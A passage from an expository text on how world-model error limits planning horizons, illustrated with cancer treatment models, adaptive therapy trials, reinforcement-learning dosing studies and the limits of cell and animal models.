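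This exchange rate looks poor partly because the tolerance stays at one point while the total reward at stake grows. One point is 9 per cent of the highest possible value when the horizon is 11, but only 1 per cent when it is 101. A modeller who tolerates reversals of up to one-eleventh of the highest value at every horizon gets a much better return on accuracy:

| Per-step error | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of one-eleventh of the highest value |
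|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,001 |

Extending the remission example to two drugs shows that the formula's limit on the horizon cannot be raised. One drug keeps every patient in remission, the other lets 1 per cent relapse each month, and the model swaps the two, a per-step error of 0.01. With an effective horizon of 11, the model values the worse drug at 11 and the better one at 10, while the true values are 10 and 11, so choosing the drug the model favours loses exactly 1. With a horizon of 100 and the same per-step error, the two values are 100 and about 50, so the loss is about 50.

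The safe horizon H is a worst-case guarantee, so a planner may look much further ahead and still choose well, because most models do not get the two most important actions exactly backwards. The formula also uses the largest error for any state and action, so one badly modelled state shortens the safe horizon even if no sensible plan would reach it. This guarantee, too, covers only models with finitely many states and actions.

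Using the formula also requires knowing δ, which takes a lot of data. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, it takes about 2,500 observations to reduce the typical error in the estimated probability to 0.01. The AI Clinician had about 13 observations for each combination of state and dose.

### Planning less far ahead

The task determines how much later rewards matter, but a planner can shorten its effective horizon by using a discount factor lower than the true one. This can improve its results in the real environment.

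Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested how the best planning horizon depends on model accuracy, using 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions each. For each problem, they simulated data sets of 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each and estimated a model from how often each outcome occurred. They planned in that model with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, then scored each resulting policy in the real problem with the true factor, 0.99. The best factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to looking less than three steps ahead in a task where 100 steps matter.

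The explanation resembles the optimiser's curse. With a discount factor of 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the transition probabilities are. As the factor rises, more policies become candidates, meaning policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising the factor never removes a candidate, and that when it is near 1, at least a quarter of the 1,024 possible policies in problems of this size are candidates. A longer horizon therefore adds candidates, and when data are scarce, many of the extra ones look good only because of chance patterns in the data.

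Jiang and colleagues also derive a limit on the total loss from ignored reward and model error. The loss from ignored reward is at most the true effective horizon minus the planning horizon. The limit on the loss from model error grows at least with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so more data justify a longer horizon.

The same trade-off appears when the model is accurate but the planner has too little time to search it. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner that samples simulated runs before each decision, on a standard problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs per decision, the planner always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

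The random problems probably exaggerate how short a horizon should be. Each action leads to one of five states chosen at random from ten, so its effects fade within a few steps and a short-sighted planner misses little. In other tasks, short horizons exclude the best solutions. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

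The loss is large for the invented tumour from the first section. Suppose a planner uses the fine model, with resistant cells and competition, but looks only ten months ahead and picks whichever treatment leaves the smaller tumour then. At month 10, continuous treatment leaves far fewer cells than the schedule that holds the tumour at half its size. The planner therefore picks continuous treatment, and the patient relapses in half the time. Even a perfect model would not help, because the other schedule's advantage appears only after month 10.

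A modeller can use the data to choose the planning horizon. To choose a discount factor, which sets the effective horizon, Jiang and colleagues planned in a model built from two-thirds of their observations and scored the policy in a second model built from the rest, rotating the thirds. At each data size, this did almost as well as the best fixed discount factor they compared, although a second model built from few observations can make short-sighted policies look better than they are. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, according to how much model error accumulates around it, so the planner can look further ahead where the model is more accurate.

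### Long runs in recent world models

Many current planners still simulate only short runs. In the version that Spieler and Behnke tested, the robot-control program TD-MPC2 simulates three steps ahead and replans after every action. It uses a learned estimate of the reward beyond the third step, which avoids a long chain of predictions but can also be wrong.

In *HaM-World* (2026), researchers trained a world model for each of four simulated control tasks, then varied only the number of steps the planner simulated. The best number was between 6 and 14 on every task. At 20 steps, the planner still performed better than at the usual six on one task, balancing a pole on a cart. On the other three, performance was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at six steps, and planning took roughly three to five times as long.

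A world model that predicts single steps more accurately can still produce worse long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of the world model LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error performed worst when the goal was far away. As the distance to the goal changed, success rates across the three versions varied between 12 and 54 per cent, or between 14 and 80 per cent with a larger search budget.

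The paper suggests that a more accurate model may give the planner sharper differences between scores, which lead it to choose extreme actions. But the three versions also differed in how many past images they used, and three are too few to separate the explanations. The result covers one task and one type of planner, so it shows only that one-step accuracy can be misleading.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and the agent practised only inside this model. The agent's hardest task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

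In 1,000 hour-long attempts at the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond without practising in the game. Training inside the model helped most with the hardest items.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds without simulating 24,000 steps. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. During the test, a fixed list of prompts led it from one intermediate task to the next, so it did not have to discover the overall plan. It also received a real image from the game at every step, which stopped prediction errors from accumulating. The low success rate with diamonds is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the model's prediction errors grow.

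In a second, more direct test of the model, a person played inside it and tried to complete 16 tasks that required hundreds of actions, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model but only five in the best of the earlier models tested, where large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. Hafner and colleagues still call Dreamer 4's model "far from a full clone of the game". It stays consistent only within its 9.6-second memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

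Part of the improvement comes from steps to limit compounding error. The model learns from noisy past images, and when it generates a long video, it adds a little noise to its own earlier output so that small flaws in that output matter less. This serves the same purpose as Talvitie's training on flawed states. Hafner and colleagues also changed the network to predict the clean image directly, because small errors in the usual kind of output built up over successive frames. With this and related training changes, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos fell from 124 to 57 for 20-second runs.

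Hafner and colleagues trained the same kind of model on recordings of real robots. People could steer the simulated robot to pick up objects, turn over a bowl or move a towel. The main results are example videos and don't include a success rate for plans carried out on a real robot. A convincing video is weaker evidence than a test on a real robot, as the missed grasps in Sommer and Schilling's experiment show.

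### When errors cancel or feedback corrects them

How fast a model's error grows depends on whether the errors at each step point the same way. Suppose a model's predicted position for a robot is off by 1 centimetre at each step. If the errors all point the same way, the prediction is 1 metre out after 100 steps. If their directions are random, most of them cancel and the typical error is about 10 centimetres. Errors caused by an omitted fact usually point the same way, so they are less likely to cancel.

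The system can also shrink or magnify errors. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor and adds 1 unit. With a factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 units, however long the run. After 100 steps, it reaches 100 units with a factor of 1 and about 138,000 with a factor of 1.1. A cooling room behaves like the first case, because two rooms that start at different temperatures both approach the outside temperature. A growing tumour behaves like the last, because a small difference in the number of cells grows with the tumour.

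A growing error may matter little if the decision depends on something else. In the invented tumour, for instance, an error in the initial number of resistant cells grows with the tumour, but even a tenfold error shifts the predicted relapse by only about three months.

Feedback from the world can correct many of the remaining errors. A robot following a policy can steer back if it drifts off its route. A planner that replans from a real observation after every action needs accurate predictions only as far ahead as it looks each time, which is why short simulated runs work for so many control tasks.

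This correction works only if the observation reveals the error while there is still time to act on it. A doctor who measures a tumour every month can correct a wrong prediction of its size and change the dose. But if the model leaves out resistant cells, the scans do not reveal the error until few cells remain that the drug can kill.

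## Tumour growth models and cancer treatment schedules

Oncologists used simplified tumour models to plan treatment decades before anyone gave such a model to an AI planner. From the 1960s they added detail in stages, and each addition changed which schedule looked best. Doctors later tested several of these schedules in trials, so we can compare the models' predictions with patients' outcomes.

### A fixed fraction of cells per dose

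The log-kill rule is the oldest of these models, and the coarse version of the invented tumour follows it. In 1964, Skipper, Schabel and Wilcox reported that a given dose of chemotherapy killed a fixed fraction of leukaemia cells in mice, however many cells there were. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* gives an example with two drugs. If the first kills 99 per cent of the cells and the second kills 99 per cent of the survivors, one cell in 10,000 is left. Each tenfold reduction counts as one "log", so together the drugs kill four logs.

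The rule favours high doses. Skipper's team gave some mice a small dose every day and others a single large one. According to *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support*, the single dose shrank the cancer more and was more likely to cure it, even though the daily doses added up to more drug. The team concluded that doctors should give as much chemotherapy as often as patients can tolerate, an approach oncologists call the maximum tolerated dose.

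The mice had a cancer in which most cells were dividing and sensitive to the drug, and the rule works well for some human cancers of that kind. The rule inspired a four-drug treatment for childhood leukaemia. It also fits R-CHOP, a drug combination that cures many patients with an aggressive lymphoma, because the logs killed by each drug add up as the rule predicts.

After surgery for a solid tumour, a patient may have only 10,000 to a million cancer cells left. Three drugs that each kill 90 per cent of cells should together leave one in a thousand, so two rounds should reduce a million cells to one, and six should cure the patient even if the tumour regrows a little between rounds. But *The pharmacologic basis of high dose chemotherapy with haematopoietic stem cell support* reports that chemotherapy after surgery did not cure the vast majority of these patients. Researchers attributed the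 failures to drug-resistant cells.

Many oncologists responded by raising the dose, because laboratory experiments had shown that larger doses kill a larger fraction of tumour cells. The main obstacle was that very high doses destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. By the 1980s, doctors could collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, give a dose that would otherwise be fatal, and return the cells afterwards. *Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?* calls this a full-scale application of the cell-kill idea and reports that it was generally less successful in solid tumours.

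The clearest evidence came from randomised trials in breast cancer. An American trial, CALGB 9082, compared high-dose chemotherapy plus stem-cell support with lower doses of the same drugs. Women in the high-dose group relapsed somewhat less often, but more of them died from the treatment, and overall they did not live longer. Other trials also showed no clear survival benefit.

*The analysis of relapse-free survival curves* uses a model to explain why a larger dose could add so little. If some tumours are completely resistant, the share of patients who stay free of relapse approaches a ceiling, however many logs the treatment kills in the other tumours. The paper starts from a five-year relapse-free rate of 65 per cent in CALGB 9082, whose patients had cancer in ten or more lymph nodes. It estimates that only 48 per cent of the tumours were sensitive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval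 of 29 to 67 per cent. (The relapse-free rate can exceed the share of sensitive tumours because some women would not have relapsed within five years anyway.)

This estimate assumes that each tumour is either completely resistant or so sensitive that treatment kills at least nine logs of cells, which is surely too simple. But the model also shows why early results could mislead, because a treatment that kills three logs produces almost the same relapse curve in the first year as one that kills nine, and the difference becomes clear only later.

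For most of these women, high-dose chemotherapy was a false solution. The log-kill rule correctly predicted that a larger dose would kill more of the sensitive cells, but in many patients the resistant cells determined the outcome.

### Regrowth between doses

*Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?* argues instead that the failure in solid tumours happened because the cell-kill rule does not fit how they grow. Solid tumours tend to grow more slowly as they get larger. *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* summarises Norton and Simon's proposal from the 1970s that the damage a drug does is proportional to the tumour's growth rate at the time of treatment. If so, a dose kills a larger fraction of a small tumour than of a large one, but the few cells that survive also grow back fastest.

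We can work out what this implies for the timing of doses by assuming that the tumour follows the Gompertz curve, a standard formula for slowing growth. Let N be the number of tumour cells, K the largest number the body can support, and y = ln(K/N), which measures how far the tumour is below its maximum size. On the Gompertz curve, the tumour's relative growth rate is ry, where r is a constant, so each week without treatment multiplies y by e⁻ʳ. Under Norton and Simon's assumption, each dose multiplies y by a fixed factor greater than 1.

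Suppose K is 10¹², the tumour starts with a million cells, r is 0.05 per week and each dose multiplies y by 1.3 (all invented numbers). At the start y is 13.8, and just after the fourth dose it is

13.8 × 1.3⁴ × e^(−0.05 × weeks of rest)

Leaving three weeks between doses gives nine weeks of rest, and about 12 cells remain. Leaving two weeks gives six weeks of rest, and an average of 0.2 cells remain, which probably means a cure. Both schedules use the same amount of drug.

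In this model, closer spacing helps only if it eliminates the tumour. The value of y depends on the number of doses and the total time elapsed, not on the order of doses and rests. If some cells survive under both schedules, the two tumours will therefore be the same size on any date after both courses have finished, so closer spacing does not delay relapse.

*Dose-dense chemotherapy for breast cancer* (Hudis, 2000) gives further reasons to shorten the gaps between doses instead of raising the dose. The benefit of some of the most active breast cancer drugs seems to level off near the top of the normal dose range. Patients who relapse can also respond to the same drugs again, which suggests that the first course left sensitive cells behind.

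A large randomised trial, CALGB 9741, tested this "dose-dense" approach in women whose breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Those given chemotherapy every two weeks relapsed less often and lived longer than those given it every three weeks, although the difference was modest. A later pooled analysis of many randomised trials also found fewer relapses and deaths with dose-dense treatment. These results support the schedule more than Norton and Simon's model, because shorter gaps also leave less time for regrowth under the log-kill rule.

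### Keeping sensitive cells alive

High-dose and dose-dense chemotherapy both aim to kill as many cancer cells as possible. Adaptive therapy, like the half-size schedule for the invented tumour, instead preserves some sensitive cells to hold back resistant ones. It is meant for cancers that doctors can't expect to cure.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, tested the idea in men whose prostate cancer had spread and kept growing despite treatment that suppresses testosterone. The standard drug, abiraterone, blocks an enzyme that tumours use to make their own testosterone. The model has three types of cell: one needs testosterone from outside, one makes its own, and one does without it and so resists the drug. Each type grows according to

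dxᵢ/dt = rᵢxᵢ(1 − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ/Kᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of cells of type i, rᵢ is their growth rate, Kᵢ is the number that the surroundings can support, and aᵢⱼ measures how strongly cells of type j slow the growth of cells of type i. Abiraterone lowers Kᵢ for the two sensitive types. During breaks in treatment, the sensitive cells outcompete the resistant ones, because resistance uses up resources and is a disadvantage without the drug.

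The trial's rule used PSA, a blood protein whose level roughly tracks tumour size. Doctors stopped abiraterone when a patient's PSA had fallen to half its original level and restarted it when the PSA returned to the original level.

In the first report, one of 11 patients had progressed on scans, and the median time to progression was at least 27 months. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, followed a larger group for longer:

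| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still in the trial without progression in January 2022 | 4 | 0 |

The model's predictions had been far too optimistic. In two representative simulated patients, it predicted that the rule would stop resistant cells from ever taking over, using about 1 per cent of the standard amount of drug or less. The first 11 real patients needed 47 per cent on average, and most of the 17 eventually left the trial. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in drug use to the simulated drug, which starts and stops working immediately. Real drugs act more gradually, and doctors could change treatment only about every four weeks. A model can evidently produce a useful schedule even when its predictions of how well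 that schedule will work are badly wrong.

The schedule's usefulness remains uncertain because the trial did not randomly assign patients to treatments. The researchers drew the comparison group from the hospital's records of men who met the entry requirements but had received standard treatment. The two groups also had different rules for progression. If a man on the adaptive schedule had cancer growth on scans during a break from abiraterone, he restarted the drug and could return to the schedule if he responded. For him, only progression during treatment counted as failure. Men on continuous treatment had no breaks, so any progression counted.

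The survival figures do not have this problem. Patients on adaptive therapy died at about 0.41 times the rate of the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but that interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The result is still notable for 33 patients, though it can't rule out that healthier men joined the trial.

Mistry published a critique of the 2017 report. In *Response to Mistry*, the trial's researchers defend the comparison by pointing out that the groups had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread. They concede that the control group was not randomised and that its doctors had not routinely measured LDH, a blood marker that may help to predict survival. They also report that adaptive therapy still did better when they assumed that every patient who was still doing well progressed on the day of writing.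 This assumption deals with the short follow-up, but only random assignment can deal with differences between men who join a trial and men who don't. Two randomised trials, ANZadapt in prostate cancer and ACTOv in ovarian cancer, are designed to compare adaptive with standard dosing.

An earlier randomised trial, sometimes taken as evidence against the idea, compared continuous with on-and-off hormone therapy in men with newly diagnosed metastatic prostate cancer. After a median follow-up of 9.8 years, neither was better. Zhang and colleagues point out that all the men first received about eight months of continuous treatment, and could stop only if their PSA had fallen below 4. In the competition model, the initial treatment kills nearly all the sensitive cells, so the later breaks achieve nothing. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers worked it out after they knew the result,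 so it supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues fitted a simpler two-type model to the trial data and found that the planning model had also underestimated a central parameter, the competitive effect of sensitive cells on resistant ones relative to the reverse effect, by a factor of two to three. This error may have done little harm because doctors timed treatment by each patient's PSA, not by dates calculated in advance. Simulations with the new values suggest that patients would do better still if doctors stopped abiraterone promptly once the PSA had halved, but the trial did not test this.

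### Schedules learned in simulated patients

AI planners now use models like these to search for better schedules. The evidence for the schedules described below comes only from simulated patients, although some of the simulations use values fitted to real patients.

In *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much a planner loses when it has too few actions to choose from. They simulated seven men with prostate cancer, using growth rates that other researchers had estimated from the men's PSA records. The simulated tumours contain treatment-sensitive and treatment-resistant cells that compete for space. Every 30 days, the doctor measures the tumour and decides whether to treat. Progression means growth to 20 per cent above the tumour's original size.

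Their work builds on that of Gallagher and co-authors (2024), who trained a neural network to choose treatments in a similar model. The results suggested that a doctor could simply treat whenever the tumour is above a single threshold size. In the simulations, this rule delayed progression for longer and used less drug than the two-threshold rule in the abiraterone trial. But it still commits the patient to treatment for the whole time until the next visit.

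Ma and colleagues let the treatment stop partway through the 30 days. For each patient, they searched for the best threshold and the best number of treatment days. The table gives the number of days until progression:

| Patient | Continuous treatment | Two thresholds, as in the abiraterone trial | One threshold, 30 days of treatment | One threshold, best number of treatment days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
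| 25 | 1,076 | 1,844 | 2,565 | 2,967 (19 days) |
| 20 | 1,501 | 1,861 | 1,922 | 2,012 (22 days) |
| 99 | 1,293 | 1,498 | 1,512 | 1,541 (18 days) |
| 78 | 1,252 | 1,454 | 1,468 | 1,491 (15 days) |
| 85 | 682 | 751 | 758 | 777 (26 days) |
| 101 | 1,302 | 1,487 | 1,489 | 1,505 (18 days) |
| 12 | 924 | 976 | 980 | 980 (30 days) |

For patient 25, the all-or-nothing choice excludes a schedule that would delay progression by another 402 days. Ma and colleagues confirmed this with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. A learner that could choose only 0 or 30 days of treatment did worse than one that could choose 0 or 19. A third learner, free to choose any number of days from 0 to 30, did better again, by a median of 213 days. (The paper also gives this gain as 234 days, but 213 fits its other figures.)

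But patient 25 is an outlier. The extra option adds between 0 and 90 days for the other six patients, and less than a month for most. Finer actions are therefore not always worth having, and a modeller can't tell how much they matter without knowing the patient's growth rates.

The best schedule for patient 25 is also fragile. Raising the threshold delays his progression, up to about 99 per cent of the tumour's original size. Just above that point, treatment starts too late to control the sensitive cells and the tumour soon progresses. The search therefore led to a threshold right next to those at which the schedule fails. When Ma and colleagues added random delays to his appointments, this threshold quickly lost much of its advantage. A lower threshold was somewhat less effective without delays but still worked with average delays of up to a week.

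These results depend on how the cells compete. Ma and colleagues assume that sensitive and resistant cells slow each other's growth equally, while Zhang and colleagues estimated from the trial data that sensitive cells have a much stronger effect on resistant ones. In the simulations, partial treatment also helps less when resistant cells grow faster.

A planner whose model leaves out competition between cells produces a very different schedule. In *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, Alizade and Hajipour (2026) trained a learner to choose daily doses of three lung cancer drugs. Their model has eight types of cell, one for each combination of resistance to the three drugs. All eight grow at the same rate and do not affect one another, so keeping sensitive cells alive does not help the patient in the model. The learner raises the doses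 to their maximum early and reduces a tumour of about 460 billion cells to 80.

All 80 of those cells resist all three drugs. At the model's growth rate they double about every 70 days, so they would need roughly six years to rebuild the tumour. The tumour stays below the size that counts as progression throughout the 211-day simulation. Lung cancer patients typically go four to seven months without progression, but Alizade and Hajipour warn against comparing that directly with their result, which they describe as an upper bound under ideal conditions, not a clinical prediction.

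The dose limits are also looser than they appear. The learner may give up to 50 mg/m² of each drug each day. The paper compares this with standard doses such as 50 to 75 mg/m² of cisplatin, but doctors give those once per treatment cycle. Only the model's simplified limits on drug concentration and toxicity prevent the learner from giving 50 mg/m² every day.

The two schedules are for different cancers and different drugs, so they do not directly contradict each other. But whether a planner preserves sensitive cells or kills them as fast as possible depends mainly on whether its model includes competition.

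### When a simulated patient differs from the model

Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021), in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, tested a planner that has the right equations but the wrong parameter values for a patient. Their model tracks dividing and resting cells in the bone marrow over 21 days of chemotherapy. The score rewards high doses and a healthy marrow. It uses dose as a proxy for killing cancer cells and does not count the cells themselves.

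Eastman and colleagues compared two planners, both developed using only a model of an average patient. The first used optimal control, a mathematical method that calculates the best schedule in advance, and gave every patient that schedule. The second, a learning program, chose each day's dose using the patient's marrow measurements from the previous ten days. The researchers then simulated three groups of 200 new patients, whose marrow values differed from the average by up to 15, 20 and 25 per cent respectively.

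The fixed schedule averaged 94, 90 and 88 per cent of the best possible score in the three groups. The learner averaged within 1.2 per cent of the best possible score in every group and never fell more than 7.5 per cent short of it.

Eastman and colleagues say the learner did better because it received feedback, which the fixed schedule could not use. To make the comparison fairer, they calculated the best schedules for 1,000 other simulated patients. Each day, the improved planner found which of the 1,000 had marrow measurements most similar to a new patient's, and gave the new patient the dose that suited that match. With differences of up to 15 per cent, this planner slightly outperformed the learner. With larger differences, the learner's median scores were again higher, by 6 to 8 percentage points.

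So most of the advantage came from measuring the patient. The test also covers only one kind of error. The simulated patients follow the same equations as the model, and the marrow measurement responds directly to the error the planner has to correct. Marrow measurements would not reveal resistant tumour cells.

Dua, Ma and Newton (2021), in *Are Adaptive Chemotherapy Schedules Robust?*, studied how chance affects a two-drug schedule. They designed the schedule in a smooth model, which treats the tumour as infinitely large and so has no random variation. Some cells are sensitive to both drugs, and two other groups each resist one drug. The researchers timed the switches between drugs so that the mix of cells returned exactly to its starting point, which meant the cycle could repeat forever in the smooth model.

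They then applied the same schedule to 10,000 simulated tumours of 100,000 cells each, in which cells divide and die at random. The spread in the tumours' mix of cells, measured along its widest direction, grew from 0.04 after the first cycle to 0.26 after the fifth. From about the third cycle, a single type of cell began to take over some tumours.

Dua and colleagues conclude that such schedules need very accurate models and measurements, but also find that the effect on tumour growth seems small. In models of this kind, random variation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, so it would be about 100 times smaller in a tumour of a billion cells. Since the spread grows about 1.6-fold per cycle, a tumour of that size would take about ten more cycles to drift equally far. However, errors in measuring the mix of cells do not shrink as the tumour grows.

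Dua and colleagues' schedule repeats the same doses at the same times regardless of how the tumour responds, although they call it adaptive. The abiraterone trial's rule did adjust treatment to the tumour's response, and would have corrected some of this drift. But it used only PSA, which does not show how many of the cells are resistant.

Recent reviews are cautious about such planners. Rabiei, Rempala and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology*, list simulator artefacts and mismatches between model and patient among the main risks of using AI to choose treatments. Yadav and Gupta (2026), in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, consider reinforcement learning less mature in oncology than other kinds of machine learning, and argue that its use in patients depends on reliable simulators and safety testing.

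### Models that generate scans

Some researchers now train neural networks to predict what a tumour will look like after treatment, instead of writing equations for a few types of cell. *Medical World Model* (2025) applies this to liver cancer. Doctors often treat this cancer by injecting chemotherapy into the artery that feeds the tumour and then blocking the artery, and they have to choose the drugs and blocking materials.

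The system has three parts. A model that interprets both images and text proposes treatments based on the patient's CT scan. A second model generates the three-dimensional scan it predicts would follow each treatment. A third estimates the patient's risk from the real scan and each generated one. The system uses these estimates to discard poor options and choose among the rest.

*World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) describes Medical World Model as the first medical world model to predict images of future disease from treatment decisions. The survey also covers its successor, CLARITY, which plans treatment for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and outperformed it by 12 per cent on a set of glioma scans. Unlike the dosing planners above, these systems learn from real patients, but a comparison on past scans does not show that patients live longer if doctors follow the systems' recommendations.

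A generated scan can include details that a cell count leaves out, such as the tumour's shape and position. But it can show what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment only if the network has learned the treatments' real effects. Gao, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeWM* that hospital records contain only the treatment each patient received and one follow-up scan. Training on these records may lead a network to confuse doctors' past choices with the effects of the treatments, the same confounding that affected the sepsis planner.

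Gao and colleagues' own system considers a treatment only if enough comparable patients have received it. It then generates several possible follow-up scans for each remaining option and estimates the average survival time up to a fixed date. Requiring enough comparable patients reduces the risk of false solutions, as the AI Clinician's restriction to common treatments did, but it also excludes any treatment that doctors have not yet tried. A planner restricted this way could not have proposed adaptive abiraterone before the first trial, because no patient records would have supported it.

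## Cells, mice and simulated cells as models of the patient

A planner that considers only treatments already in hospital records cannot propose a new drug. Researchers therefore test new drugs first on cells in a dish or on mice, and use the results to decide what to test in patients. This is single-step planning in which the candidate drugs are the possible actions, the cells or mice serve as the world model, and the planner picks the drug with the best result. Errors can't build up over many steps, but a good choice still depends on how well the model ranks the candidates.

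### What a dish and a mouse leave out

A typical cancer cell culture contains one cell line, the descendants of cells from a single patient's tumour. It has no immune system, liver or blood supply. To study human tumours in a living body, researchers graft human cancer cells into mice. An ordinary mouse would reject the graft, so they use mice without a working immune system.

Both models exclude drugs that act through the immune system. Checkpoint inhibitors, for example, block a signal that stops T cells, a type of immune cell, from attacking a tumour. They have produced long remissions in some patients with advanced melanoma, but a screen using a dish of cancer cells or mice without T cells would reject them because they would have nothing to act on. Researchers had to test the approach in ordinary mice with mouse tumours.

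A model that leaves out the liver can reject useful drugs and accept useless ones. Cyclophosphamide, one of the drugs in R-CHOP, does little until the liver converts it into its active form, so it would look nearly useless in a simple cell culture. A drug that the body breaks down within minutes may kill every cell in a dish, where its concentration stays high, but never reach a useful concentration in a patient's tumour. Mice have livers, but they process many drugs faster or slower than humans do.

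A small sample of cells is also less diverse than a whole tumour. In the invented tumour from the first section, one cell in a million resists the drug. A dish with 100,000 cells from that tumour has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no resistant cells. The drug would then kill every cell in the dish, but resistant cells would survive in the patient.

Animal studies can also miss harm. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. Other differences come from how researchers run the experiments. They have often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.

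### How often animal results carry over

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combines 122 systematic reviews that compared animal and human results, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Its main figures cover the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half of these had reached some kind of human study, 40 per cent had reached a randomised trial and 5 per cent had been approved.

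This approval rate covers all 281 treatments, including those that failed in animals. *The 5% Problem*, an article on how other researchers have responded, wrongly describes it as the rate for treatments that succeed in animals. That rate is probably only a little higher, because most published animal studies report positive results.

Half of the treatments never entered a human study, and about one in ten of those that did gained approval, so the low approval rate doesn't mean that 95 per cent failed in people. *Animal to human translation*, an earlier review, describes an analysis of 101 articles that presented promising new treatments. Only 16 of the treatments reached clinical trials, but 12 of those had a positive result.

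Approval rates also differ between diseases. Regulators approved 20 per cent of cancer treatments, but that is only three out of 15. They approved 1 per cent of the 166 treatments for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20 per cent had led to human trials. Of the 83 drug treatments in these studies whose outcomes were known, only three were new drugs approved for the injury in question. Another 29 were approved for a different condition.

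Ineichen and colleagues also report an 86 per cent "concordance" between animal and human studies. This is a ratio comparing how often studies of the same treatment were positive in people and in animals, not the share of human results that animals predicted correctly. Among the 62 treatments with at least five animal studies, 79 per cent of animal studies, 62 per cent of clinical studies and 50 per cent of randomised trials were positive. Such a ratio can be close to 100 per cent even when animals are a poor guide. For example, if one treatment succeeded twice as often in people as in animals and another half as often, their ratios would average out to about 100 per cent.

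Ineichen and colleagues suspect that many animal studies and early human studies share weaknesses, such as a lack of randomisation and blinding, so both produce positive results that larger trials do not confirm. They also warn that researchers may be more likely to review fields in which some treatments have already succeeded. If so, the true approval rate is even lower.

### Drugs that work for the wrong reason

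A drug can also kill cancer cells in a dish without working the way its developers believe. Many modern cancer drugs block a particular protein that tumours supposedly need. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption for ten drugs and six target proteins. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make cancer cells that lacked the target, then gave those cells the drug.

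A drug that works by blocking a protein should have no effect on cells without that protein. But all ten drugs killed cells without their target proteins just as well as cells that had them. Five of the six target proteins were ones that cancers supposedly depend on, yet the cells grew normally without them. The sixth triggers cell death when a drug activates it. One of the drugs, OTS964, turned out to work by blocking a different protein, CDK11, which several types of cancer do seem to need.

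The Hospitalist (2019), a medical news outlet, reports that the team traced some of the mistakes to RNA interference, an older method of reducing the amount of a protein in a cell. The method can also affect other genes, so researchers may have blamed the loss of the target protein for damage that something else caused. The same laboratory had already found such a case. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, showed that breast cancer cells without the protein MELK grew normally and remained sensitive to a drug that was designed to block MELK and was already in clinical trials.

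The drugs did kill the cells, so they were real solutions in the dish, but their developers were wrong about why they worked. Doctors who select patients whose tumours make a lot of the supposed target may therefore select the wrong patients. A drug that acts on an unknown protein may also have side effects that nobody is looking for.

Lin and colleagues note that 97 per cent of pairings of a cancer drug with a type of cancer fail to progress from clinical trials to approval. Their experiments suggest one reason but can't show how many failures it explains, because the team tested only ten drugs, and only on cell lines. A protein that these cells don't need might still matter in rarer cancers or in combination with another target.

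### A better model or more candidates

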